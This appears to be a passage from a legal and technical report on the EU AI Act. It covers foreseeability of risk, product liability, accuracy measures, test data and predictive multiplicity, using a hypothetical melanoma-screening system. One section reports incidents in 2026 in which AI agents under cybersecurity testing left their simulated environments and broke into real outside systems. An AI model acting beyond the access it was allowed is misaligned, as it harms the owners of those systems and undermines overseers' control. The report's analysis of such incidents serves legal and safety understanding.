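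Some melanomas have little or no pigment. Suppose no known technique lets the system recognise them. The company can still tell clinics to send patients with pale growths straight to a doctor, narrow the intended purpose, or keep the system off the market until it improves. It might argue that Article 9(3), read literally, excludes the risk from the assessment because design can't reduce it, but the Act would then be most lenient about the worst flaws. The exclusion makes more sense for risks that depend on someone else's staff, money or decisions. In any case, Article 9(3) doesn't change how accuracy is measured under Article 15, so these melanomas still count as misses.

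### Where foreseeability runs out

Suppose that a year after the mole-checking system is released, a cosmetics firm launches a sun cream with a new pigment. The cream is invisible to the eye but makes melanomas look evenly brown in the clinical camera's images, so the system clears them. Whether this failure was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. The company could not have predicted this particular pigment's effect on its model, but any nurse could have warned it that make-up, tanning lotion or other substances on the skin change how a mole looks in a photograph.

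Courts in negligence cases have met the same difficulty. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy suffered burns when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, accepted that nobody could have expected the explosion, but still found for the boy because burns from a paraffin lamp were a foreseeable kind of injury.

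The AI Act could sensibly require providers to foresee failures in enough detail to guard against them. Without knowing about the cream, the company could have built a check that rejects photographs whose colours fall outside the range it tested. Article 15(4) supports this rule because its duty of resilience isn't limited to faults that someone predicted. If such a check would have missed the cream's effect, the company has a good case that the first failures were not a breach.

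Forbidding a use in the instructions protects the provider much less. "Do not use without a doctor's review" confirms that unreviewed use lies outside the intended purpose, but such use can still be foreseeable misuse. Article 9(5) also places information last in its order of measures, after design changes and other controls. Providers don't run the clinic, and the Act separately requires deployers to follow the instructions, so there is reason to hold the clinic responsible too. But that doesn't justify the company's decision to leave out a sign-in screen that would have cost little. If the company had included the screen and the clinic had paid a programmer to remove it, the company could more plausibly say that such behaviour was not "readily predictable".

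It is harder to say whether a developer must foresee a risk that only specialists know about. Suppose two papers in a small dermatology journal report that ink from surgical marker pens confuses image classifiers. Article 9 refers to "known" risks without specifying who must know them. A company would benefit from knowing less if the test covered only what its staff actually knew, but a small firm would have to read every journal if the test covered everything published. The word "reasonably" suggests that the standard is what a competent provider in that field would know. A company selling melanoma software should have dermatologists among its advisers and should search the literature on skin-image software, so it ought to find the two papers. It would have a better excuse for missing the result if it had appeared only in a journal on printing inks.

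### How an incident moves the boundary

The list of foreseeable risks grows over time. Under Article 9(2)(c), the provider must evaluate further risks using data from its post-market monitoring, the Act's term for collecting experience from systems in use. Once the first clinic reports that the sun cream hides melanomas, the company has to assess that risk and decide what to do, even though it had no reason to think of it before release. If a second clinic has the same failure six months later and nothing has changed, the company can no longer say the failure was unforeseeable.

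The same reasoning applies to incidents with other companies' products. Article 9(2)(a) covers known risks in general, so a competitor's published failure becomes a known risk for every company whose product works in a similar way. This creates an unfortunate incentive to keep quiet, since the first company to publish an incident makes the next one harder to excuse for everyone, itself included. The separate duty to collect and review experience works against that incentive, because a company that avoids looking for problems breaches that duty.

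### How other laws use foreseeability

Other laws that ask what a developer could have known would treat the mole company somewhat differently.

| Law | What someone must have been able to foresee or discover | Whose knowledge counts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Risks in intended use and predictable misuse | Probably a competent provider's | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
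| Negligence | The kind of harm | A reasonable person's in the defendant's position | In force, as national or state law |
| Product Liability Directive | The defect, if the maker wants to use the development-risk defence | The most advanced accessible knowledge | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Algorithmic discrimination | A developer or deployer using reasonable care | Repealed before it took effect |

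Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone else harm. The classic case on foreseeability began in Sydney Harbour in 1951, when furnace oil leaked from the ship *Wagon Mound* and drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Two days later, molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the people in charge of the ship could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, held that they therefore did not have to pay for the fire, even though they had carelessly spilled the oil.

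The owners of other vessels burnt in the same fire won a separate case. In 1966 the Privy Council accepted evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. It held that a reasonable person does not ignore a small but real risk when removing it is easy and costs nothing. In the earlier case, the wharf owners had reason not to argue that anyone could have foreseen a fire, because this would have raised questions about their own welders. The courts therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether the fire was foreseeable, largely because they had different evidence about what engineers knew. A mole company that keeps a record of its literature searches and expert advice will be better able to prove what it could have known.

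American lawyers often express the cost side of the question with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an update to the clinical camera could silently shift its colours, and the resulting missed melanomas would cause a loss of €2 million a year. An automatic colour check costing €50,000 a year would prevent the whole loss. Under the formula, leaving out the check is negligent if a careful company would put the chance of such an update above 2.5 per cent. If it would put the chance at 1 per cent, the expected loss is €20,000 and the omission is not negligent. If another country's health service then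 reports that this has happened, and a careful company would now put the chance at 20 per cent, the expected loss is €400,000 and the same omission is negligent.

Courts rarely have figures this precise, and many people object to putting a price on a missed cancer. The formula still shows how foreseeability matters, because P is the probability that a careful person would have estimated beforehand. A risk that nobody could have imagined therefore adds nothing to the expected loss. The AI Act may be stricter than the formula. Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which on its face makes the colour check necessary even at 1 per cent. The word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) leaves some room to argue about cost, but less than the Hand formula does.

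Negligence law in Europe remains national. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament's centrist groups were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

### The development-risk defence

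The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends the European Union's common rules on compensation for defective products to software. The injured person doesn't have to show carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning.

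Foreseeability also matters to what lawyers call the development-risk defence. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive's recitals, in the text from the Council of the EU, set the standard as the most advanced level of accessible knowledge, regardless of what the particular company knew. The two papers on marker ink would therefore probably defeat the defence even if every competitor had overlooked them.

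The word "accessible" limits the test. The Court of Justice introduced that limit in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), on the earlier version of the directive. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European manufacturer could not fairly be expected to know of that work. The example now looks dated because online search and machine translation bring far more of the world's research within the same test.

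The defence depends on what scientists could have discovered when the company first sold the product or "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Under the directive's definition, a manufacturer that can send out software updates still has control. If researchers discover the sun cream problem two years after release and the mole company can still update its software, the company will struggle to rely on what scientists knew on the day of sale.

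The directive's treatment of misuse differs slightly from the AI Act's. Under its recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and foreseeable use includes the behaviour of someone who loses concentration. But the recitals describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour. Recital 65 of the AI Act leaves out "lawful", and the draft standard includes intentional misuse. If a clinic unlawfully drops the doctor's review, the AI Act may have required the mole company to plan for that, but in a compensation claim the company could still dispute whether the use was foreseeable.

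Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft laws. Germany has since finished in time, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported on 1 December that its new rules would cover apps and AI systems from the 9th. Austria had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so injured people in a late country have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

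The defence will also differ between countries, because Article 18 allows member states to exclude it, as Finland will continue to do. Reed Smith reports that Hungary limits it for medicines and that Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. The Czech, Danish, Dutch and Swedish drafts retained it in June, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). A defect in the mole system that no scientist could have discovered would therefore leave the company liable in Finland but not in Germany.

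The directive compensates only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. If a recruitment system wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant gets no compensation under it, even if the mistake was foreseeable.

### The duty that Colorado repealed

In the United States, Colorado came closest to applying a foreseeability test to that kind of harm. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the state's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to notify the attorney general of discrimination that was "known or reasonably foreseeable".

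The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It has no duty of care and requires no annual impact assessments, but it keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In May, a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still have delayed the law's start, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the start date as 1 January 2027.

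Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a duty much like Colorado's original one, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025. California's law on the most advanced AI models, which its governor signed that September, applies the word "foreseeable" to far larger harms than a recruiter's software turning away qualified people. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of very large harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, and requires developers to publish how they assess such risks.

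Colorado repealed its duty before it took effect, so no court has decided which kinds of discrimination a developer should have foreseen. European judges will therefore have no Colorado rulings to consult when they interpret the similar words in Article 9.

### Systems without a fixed purpose

The steps in Article 9 assume that the provider can say what its system is for. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot that also writes code and summarises documents, has too many possible uses and misuses for anyone to list.

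For many of these systems, the problem does not arise under Article 15, because the use rule in Article 6 depends on the use the provider intends. Foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. It only widens the duties of a provider whose system is already high-risk. However, a company that changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* quotes a lawyer who calls this rule a potential "massive time bomb", and gives a hypothetical example. Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without noticing.

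The employer must then foresee the failures of a system that it did not build. It has no access to the training data and may not learn when the model changes. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, unless that provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A ban in the terms of use therefore protects the supplier of a general-purpose system much better than a ban in the instructions protects the mole company. This is defensible when the supplier actually discourages the use, but harder to accept if the supplier can see that thousands of customers are screening CVs and continues to sell to them. If its advertising also recommends the assistant for recruitment, the written ban should carry little weight, because sales material helps define the intended purpose.

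A supplier that offers a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can keep the list of foreseeable uses manageable by grouping them according to the harm they could cause. For recruitment, it can test whether the system ranks equally qualified candidates differently when their names suggest a different sex or ethnic origin. That failure would matter in almost any recruitment task, so the supplier doesn't need to imagine every question a recruiter might type.

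### The agents that left their tests

In 2026, several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers, entered real outside systems during tests, which their testers had not planned for. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into such systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how such incidents intensified the European debate over who is responsible when a system causes harm before its commercial release.

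On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These cases concern general-purpose models, which the AI Act covers in a separate chapter from Article 15. Article 15 covers high-risk systems and doesn't apply yet. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the tests. That argument would be weaker if the company was already selling the model when it ran the test.

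Foreseeability matters in these cases as well, because the Act defines the "systemic risk" of the most capable models partly by their "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that an agent was unlikely to cross from a simulated network into a real one. Several published warnings now make that argument harder to make for anyone who runs such a test without checking the internet connection.

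### Whether unpredictable behaviour is an excuse

Developers sometimes argue that AI deserves more lenience than other products because its behaviour is unpredictable. The mole system derives its rules from training photographs rather than having engineers write them, and nobody can read through the result and find every error in advance. If it classifies a particular melanoma as harmless for reasons no expert can reconstruct, it seems unfair to say the company should have foreseen that error. A duty to foresee such errors would also burden small firms most, because they can afford less testing.

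The usual reply is that everyone who trains such a model knows it will make some errors nobody anticipated. The company also chose this technique, sells the product and can decide how much depends on it. The recitals to the Product Liability Directive likewise state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Stanciuc quotes a Green member of the European Parliament making a similar point: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

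The charger comparison is limited because an exploding charger has obviously malfunctioned, while a mole system that misses one melanoma in ten may be performing exactly as its provider declared. The reply also risks making every failure foreseeable. If knowing that "something may go wrong" were enough, the word "reasonably" in Article 9 would have no effect, and providers would gain nothing from careful analysis.

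The reply is convincing for safeguards that work without knowledge of the particular error. The mole company can keep a doctor in the process, compare a sample of cleared moles with later diagnoses, and make sure it can quickly withdraw a bad version. Knowing that the model will err is reason enough to do all of this, and a company that released the system with none of these safeguards could hardly excuse itself by saying it did not foresee the individual error. But this general knowledge does not justify blaming the company for failing to correct a specific flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed.

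## Choosing accuracy measures and test data

A provider cannot show that its system is accurate enough until it has decided what to measure. The AI Act leaves that decision to the provider, but Annex IV requires it to name the measures in the technical documentation and explain why they suit the system. The Commission's 2025 request for standards supports the broad reading of "accuracy" by describing it as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, as distinct from the narrower "statistical accuracy".

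*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides an accuracy evaluation into four choices: which measures to select, how to balance them against each other, how to measure them on test data, and what score to accept. The paper calls these choices "techno-normative" because each requires both technical skill and a judgement about which harms matter most. The provider has to make the first three before it can set an acceptance threshold, because a threshold of "at least 90 per cent" is meaningless until the provider has specified what is being measured and how.

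### Four outcomes and the measures built from them

Screening a person with the mole system has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a melanoma that the system flags, and a false negative (FN) is a melanoma that it clears. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a harmless mole that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless mole that it clears. The table compares a system that always answers "no" with the mole system at the company's two settings.

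| Count or measure | Formula | Always "no" | Standard setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | TP | 0 | 180 | 190 |
| Melanomas missed | FN | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | FP | 0 | 4,990 | 9,980 |
| Harmless moles cleared | TN | 99,800 | 94,810 | 89,820 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all people | 99.8% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Sensitivity, also called recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% | 95% |
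| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.067 | 0.037 |

The useless system scores highest on plain accuracy because nearly everyone tested does not have the disease. The cautious setting scores higher on sensitivity, the standard setting scores higher on precision and F1, and the two tie on balanced accuracy.

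A precision of 3.5 per cent means that only about one in 29 flagged people has melanoma. Before screening the chance was one in 500, so a flag makes melanoma about 17 times more likely. Precision matters mostly for planning, since it shows how many appointments the health service needs for each cancer it finds.

Content moderation has the same problem with rare cases. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) tested a simple keyword filter on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9 per cent were toxic. The filter was nearly 95 per cent accurate but removed only 33 per cent of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94.1 per cent accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia therefore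 interpret "accuracy" in the Act as precision and recall. Low precision means the platform is deleting lawful speech, and low recall means it is leaving illegal content online.

A high accuracy figure may also refer to a different measure from the one the reader assumes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about a skin cancer app that claimed 99.8 per cent accuracy. According to the headline, this was accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which probably means the share of cleared people who did not have it, or TN / (TN + FN). In the health service's population, the system that always answers "no" would also score 99.8 per cent on that measure.

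### How much worse a missed melanoma is

Plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a needless appointment as equally bad. The company can correct this by giving each missed case a weight, U, relative to a false alarm:

Weighted errors = U × FN + FP

The system that always answers "no" then scores 200U, and the standard setting scores 20U + 4,990. The standard setting has the lower total only if 180U is greater than 4,990, so U must be more than about 28. Most people would accept that a missed melanoma is more than 28 times as bad as a false alarm, since the cancer can kill and a false alarm usually leads to an appointment, perhaps a biopsy, and some anxious days.

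It is much less obvious which of the two settings is better. The cautious setting detects ten more melanomas, with 499 additional false alarms for each, so it is better only if U exceeds 499. Choosing a value for U, such as 100 or 1,000, requires a judgement about harm.

Choosing a measure implicitly makes this judgement. Plain accuracy sets U at 1. Balanced accuracy sets it at 499, because this population has 499 people without melanoma for each person with it, which is why the two settings tie. If melanoma were twice as common, balanced accuracy would set U at 249, although each missed cancer would be just as dangerous. A developer who picks balanced accuracy to deal with rare cases therefore makes the weight given to a missed case depend on how common the disease is.

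Some philosophers object to any such weight. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, a single U assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system. A health service could avoid stating a weight by requiring the system to find at least 95 per cent of melanomas and then choosing the version with the fewest false alarms. But it would still have to explain why it chose 95 rather than 99, and the obvious reason is that 99 would cause too many false alarms. It may be easier to agree on a range for U than on an exact figure. Anyone who puts U between 28 and 499 should prefer the standard setting to both alternatives.

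### Combined scores and what they hide

A provider that uses several measures has to decide whether to merge them into one. A popular merged score is the F-score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

With β at 1, this is the F1 score in the table. A higher β gives more importance to sensitivity, but not in proportion, so it is hard to choose a β that reflects a judgement about harm, and even harder for an outside assessor to infer the judgement from β. The value of β can also be misleading. Engineers often describe F2 as treating sensitivity as twice as important as precision, but for the mole system it still gives the standard setting 0.15 and the cautious one only 0.09. The cautious setting scores higher only once β reaches about 20.6. At that point β² is 424, while the weight U had to reach 499, so a developer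 cannot use β² as U.

The F-score also leaves out true negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to testing medical prediction models, treats this as an important flaw. If the standard setting had made the same errors among 10,000 people instead of 100,000, it would have raised false alarms for about half of the people without melanoma, but its F1 score would still be 0.067.

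Another common summary looks at the score behind the yes-or-no answer. The mole system gives each photograph a score and flags those above a cut-off, and the company's two settings are simply two cut-offs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is 1 − specificity, at every possible cut-off. The area under this curve has a convenient meaning:

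AUROC = P(a random melanoma scores higher than a random harmless mole)

Ties count as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every melanoma scores above every harmless mole. The measure is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a cut-off, but it can make a system that looks for something rare seem better than it is. With an area of 0.97, on average 3 per cent of the harmless moles still score above a melanoma, which is about 3,000 people in this population.

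The medical guide recommends reporting the AUROC together with a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease, a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. Of the people given a 5 per cent risk of melanoma, about five in a hundred should have it. If only one in a hundred does, the system may still rank everyone correctly, but doctors who trust its percentages will remove too many moles.

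For clinical usefulness, the guide suggests net benefit, which brings the weight U into the open:

Net benefit = (TP − FP / U) / number of people

If U is 100, the standard setting has the same net benefit as finding 130 melanomas with no false alarms. The equivalent figure is 90 for the cautious setting and zero for the system that always answers "no". A decision curve shows the net benefit over a range of weights, so a health service that disagrees with the company about U can look up the result for its own value.

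Combined scores are reasonable for choosing between candidate models during development, but they make poor documentation. An assessor who sees only an F-score cannot tell whether the system misses cancers or raises false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the measures separately, and note that Annex IV already requires separate accuracy figures for relevant groups of people. With separate reporting, the provider still has to weigh harms when deciding how strict to be on each measure. The simplest remedy is to publish the four basic counts, which for the mole company are 180, 20, 4,990 and 94,810. Wei and colleagues observe that readers can calculate all the derived measures from these counts.

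The European standards probably won't make the choice for the company. CEN's draft on computer vision, prEN 18281, defines about forty evaluation methods and matches them to tasks. It warns that a single universal metric would give misleading results, and says the selection and weighting of measures depend partly on the context of use and the consequences of error. The planned general standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, is not specific to any sector, according to its abstract on StandICT.eu, a website that lists technology standards. It is therefore unlikely to state how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one melanoma.

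### Test data that resemble the patients

Every figure so far depends on the test set, the data the company uses to measure its finished model. The company must not train the model on these data, or the model could score well by memorizing them. Article 10 of the Act requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

The mix of sick and healthy people in the test set can change the results greatly. Because melanoma is rare, developers often test on sets that contain far more of it than a real population does. On 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 harmless moles, the software at its standard setting would find 900 melanomas and raise 50 false alarms, a precision of 94.7 per cent. In the health service's population, its precision is 3.5 per cent. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same if the melanomas and harmless moles in the test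 set are like those seen in the clinic. A test set of textbook melanomas and obviously harmless moles would inflate those measures too.

Developers commonly use stratified sampling to keep the test set similar to the rest of the data. This preserves the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, but becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 48 combinations, so 200 melanomas would leave about four for each. Developers therefore often match each characteristic separately. A test set could then contain the right shares of women and of people with dark skin, but too few women with dark skin to show whether the system fails for them.

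High overall sensitivity can also hide poor results in a small group. Suppose ten of the 200 melanomas are on dark skin and the system finds only four of them. If it finds 176 of the other 190, its overall sensitivity is still 90 per cent. The company should report the two groups separately. It should also give the number of cases beside each percentage, because one more detection among the ten would raise that group's sensitivity from 40 to 50 per cent.

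Choosing which characteristics to match is a judgement about who or what deserves attention. Sex and age are easy to record, but the camera model or the difficulty of the case may affect the result more. Stratifying by one characteristic often means matching another less closely, so the provider should document which ones it chose and why.

Several photographs may come from the same patient. If some go into the training data and others into the test set, the model may recognise the patient's skin or the clinic's lighting instead of the signs of cancer, and its score will overstate how well it works on new patients. The company can prevent this by putting all of a patient's photographs in the same set, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this makes it harder to balance characteristics of the individual images.

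Another weakness of data from real clinics is that doctors seldom check the moles the system clears. At the standard setting, the system clears 94,830 people, of whom 20 have melanoma. If dermatologists re-examined 1,000 of these people at random, they would most likely find no missed cancer, and the company would learn little about the system's sensitivity.

Wei and colleagues faced the same difficulty with toxic comments that their filter had missed. They used a second model to group the comments the filter had let through by how likely they were to be toxic, sampled more from the groups where human labels varied most, and then weighted the results to represent all the comments let through. In their simulation, the best version of this method needed about half as many human labels as random sampling. A poor second model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because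 people still decide which comments are toxic. The mole company could similarly re-examine more of the people whose scores fell just below the cut-off, while still checking some with very low scores.

Even a representative test set is only a sample, so any measure calculated from it depends partly on chance. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is bootstrapping. The company repeatedly draws new test sets at random from the one it has, allowing the same case to appear more than once, and calculates the measure each time. The spread of the results shows how much chance may have affected the original figure. If patients have several photographs each, the company should draw patients rather than photographs, or the result will look more certain than it is. Bootstrapping cannot correct for people who are missing from the data.

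### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the company trains two versions of its model and each finds 180 of the 200 melanomas. If no patient is missed by both, the choice of which version to sell determines whether 40 patients are diagnosed or sent home. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It is a normal result of training, because small changes in the data or settings can change which patients a model misses without changing how many.

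Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a way to measure it. The developer trains many models and keeps those whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the best one. For each person, it then calculates a conflict ratio:

Conflict ratio = smaller of (models answering yes, models answering no) / all models kept

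The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models give the same result, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 100 of 250 models flag a mole and 150 do not, the ratio is 0.4. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level, δ. At δ = 0, it is the share of people for whom at least one model gives a different result from the others.

The main experiment used American census survey data to predict whether a person had a job. For each of six methods, the researchers trained 253 decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of questions, on samples of 7,000 records. The best tree was 77.6 per cent accurate. The trees disagreed least when they all learned from the same sample and differed only in their settings. Varying the data as well exposed many more disagreements, and bootstrapping the training records worked about as well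 as collecting new ones.

A developer can never train every possible model, so the researchers also checked how much disagreement a small collection of models would miss. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, an algorithm could list all of the more than two million sufficiently good decision trees of a simple kind. For 52 per cent of the people in the dataset, at least one tree disagreed with the others. With only 500 trees, the figure was 48 per cent.

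A person counts towards these percentages if even one of two million trees gives them a different prediction from the rest, so the figures don't mean that half of all decisions are arbitrary. The main experiment also used a generous tolerance of ten percentage points, which treated a tree with 67.6 per cent accuracy as comparable to one with 77.6. The finding about varied data is stronger, since it held for two other types of model with a tolerance of two points.

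The method would need changes for the mole system. The researchers rebalanced datasets in which one outcome was rare, so they did not test the method on outcomes nearly as rare as 200 cases in 100,000. If the company judged models by accuracy alone, the system that always answers "no" would easily qualify as a good model. The company would have to keep only models with similar sensitivity and similar specificity, which the researchers' framework allows.

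Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act makes individual disagreement legally relevant. Annex IV requires documentation of accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and they take "specific persons" to include individuals. The wording supports that reading, but a provider cannot test its system on people its customers have not yet met. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore suggest that providers give deployers a tool to calculate each new case's conflict ratio, and that people review the cases with high ratios. They accept that deployers currently have no duty to use such a tool.

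Nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate the conflict ratio, so it can be used on a new patient. But it measures agreement between models, not their accuracy. If all 250 models learned from photographs of light skin, they may all miss the same melanoma on dark skin, giving a conflict ratio of 0. A low ratio therefore doesn't justify skipping the doctor's review, though a high one is a good reason to look again.

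### Recruitment systems and answers nobody can check

No laboratory test can settle whether an applicant was the right person for a job in the way a biopsy can usually settle whether a mole was a melanoma. Recruitment systems also increasingly use language models, which produce text as well as scores. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 488 questions for providers of such systems. The checklist contains no measured accuracy results, but its questions show which parts of the mole company's approach would fail in recruitment.

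The system under study extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form that a computer can compare, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. It makes sense to test these stages separately because some have right answers. For example, anyone can check whether a CV mentions a nursing licence. For extraction, precision is the share of extracted facts that appear in the CV, and sensitivity is the share of relevant facts in the CV that the system extracted.

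Measuring accuracy takes a little more work when the output is free text, because two good summaries of the same CV may have hardly a sentence in common. Comparing the system's wording with a reference answer would penalise harmless differences. The provider can instead have people break each summary into separate claims and check them against the CV. An invented qualification lowers precision, and an omitted one lowers sensitivity. The checkers still have to agree on which omissions matter for the job.

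The score for each applicant is the hardest output to evaluate, because the provider has to decide what counts as a correct score. Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider chose these target labels, who assigned them, and whether they measure skills that the job needs or only stand-ins for them. Each of the obvious sources has a serious weakness:

- Past hiring decisions are easy to obtain, but they contain the recruiters' mistakes. If recruiters wrongly rejected 30 of 100 qualified applicants over 55, a system that rejects the same 30 will look perfectly accurate.
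- Later job performance is closer to what the employer wants to know, but it exists only for people who got the job. A company that hired 50 of 1,000 applicants cannot tell how many of the other 950 would have done well, so it cannot calculate the system's sensitivity.
- A panel of experts can rate every applicant, but the result depends on who sits on the panel and how it settles disagreements.

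The panel's rules affect the filter's measured accuracy. In the comment data that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people rated each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them thought so. If a larger majority were required, fewer comments would count as toxic, and the filter's precision and recall would change even though the filter and the comments stayed the same.

A recruitment provider should therefore describe exactly what its figure measures. Customers can understand and challenge a claim that a system "agrees with a panel of three recruiters in 85 per cent of cases". Calling the system "85 per cent accurate" suggests that a correct answer exists, when the provider has only the recruiters' opinions. Beside its figure, the provider should report how often the recruiters agree with each other, since a system can hardly be expected to match a panel whose members often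 disagree.

Small differences in score need similar care. The checklist includes the question of how the system shows recruiters that it cannot reliably separate two candidates. Suppose one applicant scores 81 and another 80, but rescoring the same CV can change its score by three points. Their order is then mostly due to chance. The provider could show them as tied, which would be more honest than ranking them and would leave the decision to the recruiter.

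Where no correct score exists, the provider can still test what the score depends on. Punzi and colleagues suggest ablation tests as one kind of evidence. In an ablation test, the provider removes one item from the CVs and compares the scores before and after. If removing the university's name changes the ranking a lot, the system may be rewarding family background more than ability. The test can show that the system is choosing people for a bad reason, although it can't show who should get the job.

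Many providers build on another company's closed language model. The Act requires the supplier to give them only fairly general documentation, while the details of training go to the authorities on request. The provider may therefore not be able to tell whether the model was trained on a public test set, so it should write or collect private CVs for its tests. It also can't retrain a closed model hundreds of times to calculate a conflict ratio. It could instead compare the answers it gets from several suppliers' models, or from using several versions of its own instructions. This would at least identify applicants whose ranking depends on a choice unrelated to them.

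## Setting an acceptable level and showing that it is met

Once the mole company has chosen its measures and test data, it needs a threshold to test against. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to test against thresholds they have defined in advance, and Article 9(5) constrains those thresholds by limiting how much risk may remain when the system goes on sale.

### What Article 9 requires

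The Act doesn't define the "probabilistic thresholds" in paragraph 8. The natural reading is a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as missing no more than 15 per cent of melanomas. A good threshold also includes how certain the provider must be that the system meets the limit. If the provider writes only "at least 85 per cent", nobody can tell whether 34 detections in 40 cases would be enough.

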